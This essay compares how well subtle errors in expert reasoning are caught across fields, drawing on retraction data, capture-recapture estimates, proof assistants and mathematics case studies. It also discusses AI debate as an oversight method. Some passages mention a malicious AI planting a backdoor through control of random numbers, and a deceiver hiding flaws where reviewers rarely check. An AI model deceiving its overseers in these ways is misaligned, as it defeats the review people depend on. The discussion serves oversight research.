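# How Detectable Subtle Errors Are in Expert Reasoning: Mathematics, Physics, Cryptography, Law and Medicine Compared

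## What a subtle error is and how its detection is measured

Specialists check one another's reasoning before other people rely on it. Referees read proofs before journals publish them, appeal courts review the judgments of lower courts, and a second radiologist may look at the same scan. Sometimes competent readers check a flawed argument, find nothing wrong and accept it. How often this happens and how long the errors last vary by discipline, but the differences are hard to establish because errors that nobody has noticed can't be counted.

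Isaac Newton made one such error in a letter to the diarist Samuel Pepys. In November 1693 Pepys had asked him which of three bets was the best: at least one six with six dice, at least two sixes with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly chose the first. He counted the cases and got a chance of 0.665 for the first bet and 0.619 for the second (he did not work out the third, which is 0.597). The error was in a short argument he added to make the answer obvious. He argued that the player with six dice profits from any six he throws, while the player with twelve gets nothing for a single six.

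Stigler (2006), in *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist*, pointed out that this argument proves nothing, because it never uses the probability of a six and so would apply equally to loaded dice. If the dice show a six one time in four, the ranking reverses, with a probability of 0.822 for at least one six in six dice and 0.842 for at least two in twelve. Newton overlooked that the first player also wastes sixes, since two in one throw win him only one bet.

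Part of the correspondence had been in print since 1825. Several writers discussed it from the late 1950s on, and one of them, Franklin Evans, published the loaded-dice calculation in 1961. Yet Stigler found nobody who had noticed the flaw in Newton's argument. He suggests that readers skimmed the archaic language, deferred to Newton, or held back because the numbers were right. The last explanation probably matters well beyond this case, because readers who know an answer is correct have little reason to check the argument for it.

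### The terms

A *subtle error* is a wrong step that a competent specialist can read and accept as correct. The step need not be technical, so Newton's slip qualifies even though it involves only dice. His slip was also a *repairable error*, meaning that someone can replace the wrong step and keep the original conclusion. Newton's own count of the cases replaces that step and also serves as *ground truth*, an answer that does not depend on the argument being judged.

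In a *false result*, the conclusion itself is wrong. In 1900 Charles Newton Little published a theorem about the writhe of a knot diagram, which is the sum of its crossings when each is counted as plus or minus one. He claimed that all drawings of the same knot without needless crossings have the same writhe. In 1973 Kenneth Perko found that two entries in Little's table of knots, which everybody had taken for different knots, were drawings of the same knot. The two drawings have different writhes, so the theorem was false. John Conway had also missed the duplication when he compiled his own table a few years earlier.

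How much harm undetected errors do depends heavily on which of the two kinds is more common. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* concludes that in mathematics, flawed proofs of true theorems far outnumber proofs of false ones, but it admits that its evidence is anecdotal. Almost nobody has measured error rates in mathematics systematically.

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that a given kind of scrutiny finds. It can mislead on its own, since a reviewer who objects to every line has a detection rate of 100%. One also needs the number of *false alarms*, which are correct steps reported as errors.

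*Survival time* is the number of years between an error's publication and its public discovery. It is 181 years for Newton's argument if counted from the first printing, and 74 for Little's theorem if counted to Perko's 1974 paper. Averages of survival time need care because they leave out errors that nobody has found yet. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report that the median delay before a journal retracts a paper fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two for recent ones. They take this as a sign of faster detection, but some of the fall occurs because their data end in October 2025, which limits the delay for a 2018 paper to about seven years.

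An error can continue to influence research after it is discovered. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) sampled 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in a bibliographic index. Later work had cited 212 of these (53%) a year or more after the retraction. Of the 24 citations the study confirmed, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

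### Three ways of counting

The errors that reviewers find are easy to count, but calculating a detection rate also requires knowing how many errors there were to find, which is harder.

An experimenter can set that number by planting the errors. In a *planted-error study*, the experimenter inserts known mistakes into a text or image, and the detection rate is the share that reviewers report. Software engineers did this in the 1970s, calling it bebugging, and reasoned that testers who missed a fifth of the planted bugs had probably missed about a fifth of the real ones. Medical journals have since run similar experiments on their own reviewers. If the rest of the text is sound, the design also gives a usable count of false alarms. Planted errors are likely to be easier to detect than natural subtle errors, which have already got past an author who believed them, so the measured detection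 rate is probably too high. However, volunteers with nothing at stake may read less closely than they would for a real decision, which would lower the rate. The experiment also covers only a single reading, so it doesn't measure what a whole discipline catches in thirty years of using a result.

An *audit* deals with natural errors. The auditor re-examines work that the discipline has already accepted, or a fair sample of it, to count the errors that remain. Audits are slow. German publishers hired the mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the mistakes in David Hilbert's papers before publishing a collected edition, and the job took her three years, according to an account by Gian-Carlo Rota that *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes. Auditors are also liable to accept what earlier specialists accepted, so an audit gives only a minimum count of errors unless the auditor has something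 the first readers lacked, such as more time, later data or a machine that checks the steps.

The easiest method is to wait and count the errors that come to light unprompted, through corrections, refutations, withdrawals and retractions. Such counts can cover decades and whole literatures, but they are heavily biased towards work that people read and build on, because an error in a paper that nobody uses may never surface. It is also unclear what should count as one error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical preprints produced with an internal AI model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction on which the other two depended, so the case could be counted as one error or three.

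### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Reviewers can estimate how many errors a text contains, including those nobody found, without planting any. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch more and see how many of the second catch carry a mark. George Pólya proposed this calculation for proofreaders in 1975, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) sets out the reasoning. Suppose a text contains *e* errors, and two reviewers working separately find them with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first should find about *a* = *pe* errors and the second about *b* = *qe*. If the two are independent, about *c* = *pqe* errors will be on both lists, so *ab*/*c* estimates *e* even when *p* and *q* are unknown.

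Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so an estimated 4 remain. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the remainder directly as (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*, where *a* and *b* are the reviewers' counts and *c* is the overlap. Here that is 6 × 4 / 6 = 4. The overlap also gives the detection rates. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10 errors, or 60%, and the second caught 6 of the first's 12, or 50%.

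The estimate is unreliable with numbers this small. The formula would give 7 unfound errors if the lists had shared 5, and about 2 if they had shared 7. Klazar proves that the estimate comes close to the true number when there are many errors, but his bound is too weak to guarantee any accuracy for twenty errors and reviewers of this quality.

The independence assumption is the more serious problem because some errors are harder for everyone to find, which predictably makes the estimate too low. Suppose the text contains the 20 errors above and 20 subtle ones, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding each subtle error. On average, the first reviewer finds 12 + 2 = 14 errors, the second finds 10 + 2 = 12, and they both find 6 + 0.2 = 6.2 of the same errors. The formula gives 14 × 12 / 6.2, or about 27, when the true number is 40. If neither reviewer could see the subtle errors, their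 lists would be the same as in the first example, the estimate would be 20, and the data would contain no evidence of the other 20.

If *p* and *q* vary from error to error, with averages *p̄* and *q̄*, the expected overlap is *e* × (*p̄q̄* + *k*), where *k* is the covariance of *p* and *q*. It is positive when the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The estimate then settles near *e* × *p̄q̄* / (*p̄q̄* + *k*), which is below *e* whenever *k* is positive. Reviewers with complementary skills could in principle make *k* negative and the estimate too high, but two people with the same training who look for the same things will usually make *k* positive and the estimate too low.

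*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared six capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected software requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors all six formulas were rather inaccurate. The paper recommends a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Since a journal often has only two or three referees, the method is better at showing that errors remain than at showing that few remain.

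### Why retractions are a poor measure

Retractions are the most accessible count of errors that came to light unprompted. When a journal retracts an article, it tells readers to stop relying on it. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, lists more than 65,000 in its database. Retraction rates are not error rates, because they leave out errors that nobody has noticed.

In *Mapping Academic Integrity*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) calculated retraction rates for nearly 42 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024. The overall rate was 11.82 per 10,000 articles. It was 3.49 for physics, 14.65 for the clinical and life sciences, and 33.97 for electrical engineering and computer science. Nearly every topic in mathematics fell below the overall rate. If retraction rates measured how error-prone researchers are, electrical engineers and computer scientists would be about ten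 times as error-prone as physicists.

The causes of retraction rule out that reading. Misconduct accounts for over 80% of cases, according to Zhou and colleagues, and much of it is organized through paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated articles) and faked peer review. In human–computer interaction, the retraction rate reached about 899 per 10,000, and faked peer review was involved in 2,070 of the 2,210 retractions. If honest error accounts for at most the remaining fifth of cases, journals retract no more than about one article in 4,200 because of it. Among the 12,651 retracted papers in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, journals cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, paper mills or manipulated review for 22%, image problems for 17%, plagiarism for 11% and fabrication or falsification for 7%. A retraction notice can give several reasons or none of these,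 and a journal may call results unreliable when it suspects misconduct, so the 27% is not a clean measure of honest error.

Retraction rates also depend on how willing publishers are to act. Jonas Oppenlaender's *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) compares 46,087 retractions and finds that rates differ a hundredfold between publishers. Oppenlaender attributes this partly to editorial culture and detection methods, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*. A single publisher's decision can also dominate the totals, as when Wiley caused the spike around 2023 by retracting some 11,000 papers after it bought the publisher Hindawi. In research on non-coding RNA, readers have flagged more than 9,000 articles on the discussion site PubPeer, but according to Zhou and colleagues, journals have retracted only about 3,000.

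Trends over time are no more reliable. Venturini and colleagues find that the share of papers that journals eventually retract doubled every 5.6 years between 1992 and 2021, a rise of about 36-fold. Honest carelessness cannot have grown that much. The researchers say they cannot tell how much of the rise comes from more misconduct and how much from better detection. In testimony to the US Congress in April 2026, Retraction Watch called the rising rate a sign of progress, but added that retractions still take too long and happen too seldom.

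The reasons mathematics retracts so few papers are partly conjectural. A proof contains no data or images to fabricate, which removes many of the usual grounds for retraction. And if most faulty proofs are repairable, the natural remedy is a correction or a new proof, which leaves the original article in place. There is even less data for law, since neither of the two large surveys reports a separate figure for it. Retractions in law are probably rare because the usual responses to error don't withdraw the text. A legal scholar who thinks an article is badly reasoned writes a reply, and a higher court that thinks a judgment is wrong overturns it. A low retraction rate in either discipline is therefore compatible with many errors or few.

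### Proof assistants and debate

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Mathematicians must first rewrite the definitions, the statement and the proof in that language, a task known as *formalization*. The program then accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or from steps already accepted. Anyone who tried to formalize Newton's short argument would get stuck at the point where "this player profits from any six" has to yield an inequality between two probabilities, because nothing in the argument supplies one. The program cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so a wrong definition can pass and produce a valid proof of a different statement.

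In *adversarial AI oversight*, one AI system looks for flaws in another's argument and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides. In the form called *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before the judge. The hope is that judging a flaw is easier than finding it. If one system put forward Newton's argument, its opponent would only have to propose dice that show a six one time in four. The judge could then work out two probabilities and see the ranking reverse, even if the judge could not have spotted the weakness alone. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

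## Four views on whether experts catch one another's errors

Researchers disagree about how often a capable reader finds a flaw in an expert's reasoning, and about whether other people agree that it is a flaw once somebody points it out. Some AI safety researchers think checking an argument is generally easier than producing one. Several mathematicians have concluded from experience that their colleagues hardly check at all. Others answer that mathematics is reliable anyway, for reasons that have little to do with line-by-line checking. Cryptographers and some psychologists put little trust in an expert's confidence and ask for a test.

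### Checking is easier than producing

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, based their proposal on the claim that in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false answer, while the opponent only has to find one part that fails.

Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. A judge who can only add and test single numbers would have to test the whole range to check her total. In a debate, Alice must also say how many of those primes lie in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob chooses again. After twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Doubling the range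 adds only one more round.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alone, the judge computes *H*(*q*) and can settle the problems in the class P. If an adviser may supply evidence *x*, the judge can settle problems that depend on whether some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. These form the class NP, which is thought to be larger than P, though nobody has proved it. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, the adviser needs an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 whatever *y* is. When the two sides can keep alternating, for a number of turns limited by a power of the question's length, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory limited in the same way,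 however long the solution takes. The theorem shows what debate could settle in principle if both sides played perfectly, so it can't be used to estimate how often human experts find flaws.

The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance, so much of the honest program's advantage came from that requirement. The dishonest program was also unusually constrained, because it could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them.

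Irving and colleagues call their central claim empirical and list reasons to doubt it. One is that judges may keep their initial beliefs. Another is that in a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the last disputed step may be full of terms the judge doesn't know. A later difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither side can locate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this as an open problem for debate.

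Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made the broader claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours and reviewing it takes about twelve, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on 77% of their decisions.

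That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on about 62% of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Agreement also doesn't show that committees detect errors, since two committees that both overlook an error can still agree about the paper.

Leike himself names exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given signature is yours, and buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what is in them without a laboratory test. He also concedes that material designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI system could write training code that plants a backdoor in a model only by controlling the random numbers, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it.

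Much of the disagreement about this position comes from confusing the ability to confirm a flaw with the ability to find one. The flaw in Newton's dice argument is easy to confirm, but nobody seems to have found it for 181 years.

### Expert reading is a weak filter

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, said in a 2014 lecture, *Univalent Foundations*, that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, resembles arguments they know to be correct, and comes from an author they trust. His example was one of his own papers, which several groups had studied in seminars before a key lemma turned out to be false. He said concern about such errors led him to work on proof assistants, which took up much of his later career.

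Each of Voevodsky's conditions gives a busy reader a sensible reason to move on without checking the argument. Every other reader has the same reasons, so people can come to believe an argument has been checked when nobody has checked it. Subtle errors are also most likely to survive under these conditions.

Voevodsky also doubted that readers would accept a refutation. A critic may have a counterexample but be unable to say which step of the original proof is wrong. Readers then face two conflicting arguments and may choose which to doubt by reputation. Voevodsky himself dismissed a correct counterexample to one of his results for fifteen years. If such cases are common, even confirming a flaw is harder than Irving and Leike suppose.

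Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who works on proofs about algorithms, puts more of the blame on prose. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), he identifies gaps in a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's *Calculus*, a textbook known for its rigor. The theorem says that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. Spivak begins by choosing two points *a* < *b* in the interval, although the book's definition allows an interval with only one point or none. He then applies the mean value theorem without mentioning that the function must be continuous, and ends without explaining why the final inequality proves the theorem.

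None of this makes the proof wrong. A mathematician supplies the missing pieces without noticing, but Lamport worries that a reader who fills small gaps automatically may miss a real one in the same way. Authors are even less likely to notice a gap, since they already believe the theorem and want to see it confirmed. Lamport's remedy is to break a proof into numbered steps, state a justification for each, and keep subdividing any step that isn't completely obvious.

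Lamport knew that the short proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem in John Kelley's *General Topology* contained an error, but he could find it again only by writing the proof out in steps. The theorem says that two sets have the same size if each can be matched with part of the other. It is true, so the error was repairable. A mathematician who also knew about the error at first failed to find it, and succeeded only when he typed out the whole argument in steps for Lamport to read.

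Lamport thinks about a third of published papers contain significant errors, but he did not expect machines to help most mathematicians soon. In 2011 he thought it would take decades before a machine-checked proof was as easy to write as a careful informal one, and in *Making Math More Rigorous* (2022) he still expected little change for another couple of decades. That forecast now looks too pessimistic. In 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that its model Claude, working largely on its own, had produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean. Lamport's criticism of prose proofs does not depend on the forecast, and it becomes easier to test as formalization takes less work.

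John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, extends this pessimism beyond mathematics in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for, and the manufacturer had no reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects that when people delegate safety research to AI systems, the work will likewise be bad in ways they can't see, because they don't understand the problem well enough to know what matters.

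One commenter replied that shoppers have little time and want something good enough. That is a fair point about keyboards, which can be worth buying despite hidden faults, but it is less reassuring for a security protocol or a safety argument, where one hidden fault may make the rest worthless.

### Conclusions are sounder than the arguments for them

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. He once argued, much as Voevodsky did, that the literature contains errors and that proof assistants are the way to fix them. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), he gives up that argument. He says that experts know which results they can rely on, and that many of the errors are minor and fixable. He also argues that proof assistants could not settle the serious disputes of the day. Critics of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed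 proof of the abc conjecture wanted more detail at one corollary, and nobody could formalize a step whose details were missing. Buzzard still recommends proof assistants, but more for searching, teaching and helping with new proofs than for correcting old ones.

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had earlier set out the idea that the members of a discipline may know more than their papers prove, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). On their account, mathematicians who find a published result interesting retell the proof, simplify it, generalize the theorem and use it in their own work. Each use is a small test, since a false theorem should eventually contradict something else that mathematicians know. They come to believe the theorem because it survives these tests, and by then the wording of the original proof hardly matters.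 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were hostile to formal proofs that computer programs are correct, because such proofs were so long and dull that nobody would ever retell or reuse them, so they could not earn belief in this way.

They also tell a story that is a problem for the optimists about refutation. An American and a Japanese team had published contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that topologists use to describe shapes. The teams exchanged proofs. One proof had to be wrong, and each team had a strong motive to find the mistake in the other's, but neither could. Opinion shifted toward the American answer only when a third group obtained it by another route.

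William Thurston, another Fields medallist, gave the mathematicians' version in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that knowledge of a subject lives mainly in the minds and conversations of the people who work on it, and that papers support it. In his view, people are not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but they are quite good at sensing where it might be weak. An expert compares a new claim with examples, pictures and neighbouring theorems, and may rightly doubt it before finding a wrong line. Mathematicians can usually supply missing details when pressed. Thurston thought this was why mathematics is reliable, and that formal checking contributed little.

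On this view, nearly everything that Voevodsky and Lamport say about the written record is right. Thomas Hales, who led the formal verification of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that incorrect proofs of correct statements are too abundant to catalogue. He is arguing for machine checking, but his remark also supports Thurston, because the statements were correct even though their proofs were not. One of Hales's examples is the first proposition in Euclid's *Elements*, the construction of an equilateral triangle. Euclid assumed without proof that two circles, each passing through the other's center, must meet. The construction was correct, but the gap in its proof stayed open until David Hilbert's work at the end of the nineteenth century.

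Fermat's Last Theorem fits the pattern too. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard put the chance that Andrew Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9%, said most number theorists would put it at 100%, and thought the machine-checked version added nothing mathematically. But few proofs of recent decades have had as many expert readers, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary papers.

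Results that attract few readers are a serious gap in the account, as De Millo and his colleagues admitted. They cited an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year and said that mathematicians ignore most of them. Even heavy use doesn't always expose a false result. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein's list of failed proofs, *Proof errors*, includes a theorem in category theory that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961. Many people knew and used it, according to Amnon Neeman, who outlined a counterexample four decades later, in 2002.

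### A test outside the argument exposes errors

Daniel Kahneman had studied how judgment goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others who decide well under pressure. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together to find out where they disagreed, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain stable regularities, so that what the expert notices predicts what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions and stock picking does not, yet stock pickers can be just as confident as chess masters. Kahneman and Klein therefore don't count confidence as evidence of accuracy.

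Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease himself.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply well to referees, though the two were not writing about them. A referee who passes a faulty proof will probably never hear about it, because the error may surface decades later or not at all, and nobody then writes to the people who missed it. Referees can therefore read many proofs while learning very little about which errors they overlook.

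Cryptographers have made a similar distrust a rule of their trade. In a 1998 memo to amateur cipher designers, Bruce Schneier wrote that anyone, expert or beginner, can create a cipher that they themselves cannot break. Charles Babbage noticed in the 1860s that people with even a slight acquaintance with codebreaking are strongly convinced they can devise an unbreakable cipher. A designer's failure to find an attack partly reflects the designer's own ability. It is also biased evidence, because the designer's tests are likely to miss whatever the designer overlooked while building the cipher. Schneier recommends publishing the design and letting the best cryptographers attack it for years.

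The rule still relies on expert scrutiny, since those cryptographers are experts reading one another's work. But an attacker who can recover the secret message has proved that the cipher is weak, whatever anyone's reputation, so Voevodsky's problem of two conflicting arguments doesn't arise. Ten years without a successful attack is less conclusive, because it shows only that the people who tried, and who published what they found, did not succeed.

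Leike comes close to this position in his caveats. He leaves open how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator gets no feedback from the world, and considers a reviewer who must approve code without running it. Such a reviewer might find it less work to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw. If so, the ease of checking that he sees in everyday life comes partly from being able to try things out.

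Outcomes are limited too, because they don't always show who made the error. In an example from the discussion under Wentworth's post, a hundred people each build one part of an expensive product that will fail if any part is faulty. When it fails, each of them knows there was an error but not whether it was theirs.

### The questions in dispute

The four views overlap more than their slogans suggest, and some of the disagreements may arise only because the people who hold them know different fields best. The views lead to different predictions on five questions.

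- How common are errors in work that experts have accepted? Voevodsky and Lamport expect many. Leike's optimism needs the number to be low, at least where reviewers have the time and a reason to look. De Millo and Thurston could accept almost any number of faulty proofs.
- Do the conclusions survive? Thurston's account needs most errors in mathematics to be repairable, above all in results that other people use. A run of cases like Roos's theorem would damage it badly, while a thousand gaps like Euclid's would not.
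- Does an experiment, an attack or a later outcome expose what readers miss? If so, survival times should be shorter in physics, cryptography and medicine than in pure mathematics, and shortest where the test is quick and clear. If errors last just as long in those fields, outside tests matter less than Kahneman, Klein and Schneier suggest.
- Can anyone recognize an error when there is no answer to check against? Legal reasoning is the hard case, because a higher court can overrule a judgment without any ground truth to show which court reasoned correctly. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that experts there will be confident and unreliable. Irving and colleagues need a judge who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm even so.
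- Does a deceiver or an AI checker change the odds? Nearly all the cases above are honest mistakes, and an honest author doesn't choose where to make them. A deceiver can, and Voevodsky's three conditions would serve as instructions for where to hide one. An AI checker may have the patience that human referees lack and need not defer to a famous name, but if it learned from the same literature, it may also miss the same errors.

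## Mathematics: how often are refereed proofs wrong?

If experts in any field can catch one another's errors by reading alone, mathematicians should be able to. A mathematical paper is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, so a referee can in principle repeat the whole argument. A referee in biology, by contrast, has to trust that the laboratory did what the paper reports.

### Errors that lasted, and one that did not

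In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, with no two bordering countries the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before its error was found.

Kempe knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removed such a country, X, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put X back. If the neighbours of X use only three colours, X can take the fourth. If they use all four, Kempe had to free one by swapping colours. He started from a red neighbour and collected every country that can be reached from it through only red and yellow countries, a set now called a Kempe chain. Exchanging red and yellow throughout the chain never creates a clash, because any red or yellow country that touches the chain already belongs to it.

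The argument works when X has four neighbours, but there is an error in the case of five. Suppose the neighbours, in order around X, are red (R1), green, red (R2), blue and yellow. Kempe reasoned as follows.

1. Follow the green–blue chain from the green neighbour. If it does not reach the blue neighbour, swap its colours. The green neighbour turns blue, and X can be green. The same method works if the green–yellow chain does not reach the yellow neighbour. The hard case is the one in which both chains get through.
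2. In that case, the green–blue chain and X together form a closed ring, with R2 on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. A red–yellow chain cannot cross a ring of green and blue countries. Swapping red and yellow from R2 therefore turns R2 yellow and leaves the yellow neighbour alone.
3. The green–yellow chain and X form another ring, which separates R1 from the blue neighbour. Swapping red and blue from R1 turns R1 blue and leaves the blue neighbour alone.
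4. No neighbour is red any more, so X can be red.

Each swap is valid by itself, but the first can interfere with the second. The two rings may cross at a green country that belongs to both. Part of the green–yellow ring then lies on R2's side of the other ring, where the first swap can turn some of its yellow countries red and so break the ring. The red–blue chain from R1 can now pass through the gap and reach the blue neighbour. The second swap then turns that neighbour red, so red is still not free. Kempe had checked both swaps against the original colouring, but had not checked the second against the colouring produced by the first.

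Percy Heawood published the refutation in 1890, with a map of 25 countries on which the two colour swaps interfere with each other. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, so he had refuted the argument but not the theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Jan-Erik Roos's theorem of 1961 lasted longer, standing for 41 years until Amnon Neeman's counterexample of 2002 showed that it was false as stated. The theorem concerns limits of infinite sequences of algebraic objects. In familiar settings, a condition named after Gösta Mittag-Leffler guarantees that a certain obstruction, written lim¹, is zero. Roos claimed that the guarantee holds in a much wider class of settings, but Neeman's counterexample is a setting in that class where it fails. Roos later showed that the theorem is correct with one extra assumption, that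 the setting has what algebraists call a generator.

In 1970 Irvine Noel Baker published an argument that stood for 48 years. It concerned functions of a complex variable that are smooth everywhere but are not polynomials. Baker assumed that, given any two non-overlapping regions of the plane without holes, the set of points that such a function sends into the region must be disconnected for at least one of the two. Julien Duval noticed a flaw in the argument, and in 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith proved that the assumption is false, even for a function as simple as *eᶻ* + *z*. In the abstract that Bernstein quotes, they say that later papers had reused Baker's argument, and they list the affected results.

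Vladimir Voevodsky found one of his two errors himself, and Carlos Simpson pointed out the other. The first was a false lemma in a paper that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. He noticed it in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing on the material and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step, and he then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications. The second was a 1989 claim, made with Mikhail Kapranov, that a certain kind of algebraic object can encode every shape, up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Simpson argued that such objects cannot encode even an ordinary sphere. Voevodsky dismissed this counterexample for fifteen years. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply.

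Refereeing caught a fundamental flaw in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in June 1993. The proof needed an upper bound on the size of an object called a Selmer group, and the method Wiles had adapted did not give that bound in the cases he needed. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) recounts that two referees spent a whole summer on the manuscript and emailed Wiles their questions. He could answer nearly all of them easily, but one from Nick Katz exposed the flaw. Katz had earlier sat through Wiles's lecture course on the proof without noticing the flaw. Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way round it in September 1994, and the faulty version never appeared in a journal.

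Katz and Deligne both worked through the argument step by step with its author at hand. Few papers get that treatment, even at the best journals. Bernstein's list includes a theorem that Semyon Alesker published in *Annals of Mathematics* in 1999. He retracted it in 2007, saying that nobody knew whether it was true. Two other theorems on the list appeared in *Inventiones Mathematicae*. Their authors withdrew the one from 1994 after nine years and the one from 2005 after four.

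### Bergman's reviews

Histories like these don't give an error rate, because they don't include the total number of proofs from which the errors were drawn. Neither does Maurice Lecat's 1935 catalogue, which lists some 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. In 1972 Philip Davis reported that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had said, partly as a joke, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed.

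The best human count of errors comes from 84 reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley. He wrote them for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes short reviews of papers that have already appeared in journals, and he read the papers closely enough to find many mistakes. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) counted an error wherever Bergman had reported an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the paper's author seemed to have believed.

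| | Papers reviewed | With an error | With an incorrect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews Lamport first counted, for a 1993 paper | 51 | 17 (33%) | 8 (16%) |
| All Bergman's reviews | 84 | 28 (33%) | 11 (13%) |

Lamport published the recount partly to correct himself. In talks over the previous ten years, he had said that about a third of refereed papers contain incorrect *theorems*. That is the share with any kind of error, while the share with an incorrect result is about one in eight. Two of the eight incorrect results in the first batch were wrong only because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had also found errors.

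Nearly all of the 84 papers were in or near ring theory, Bergman's speciality, so they are not a random sample. If they were, the true share of papers with an error would probably lie between 24% and 44%, and the share with an incorrect result between 7% and 22%. Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but he has no data from them. Work in which long calculations are common may well have a different error rate from work in abstract algebra.

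The definition of an error is also loose, since it depends on a guess about what the author believed. A wrong symbol counts as an error only if the author meant to write it. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some comfort from finding errors in 17 both times. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the second time he could not decide about one review and put it with the error-free ones so that the totals would match. He invited others to classify the reviews independently.

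The count is too low for other reasons as well. Bergman had no second reader, so we can't estimate how many errors he missed by comparing two readers' findings. Lamport also found that two of the papers he had counted as error-free should have been excluded, because they only corrected mistakes that Bergman had reported earlier. On the other hand, Lamport's definition includes slips that any attentive reader could fix, so a third is not the rate of subtle errors in the sense used here.

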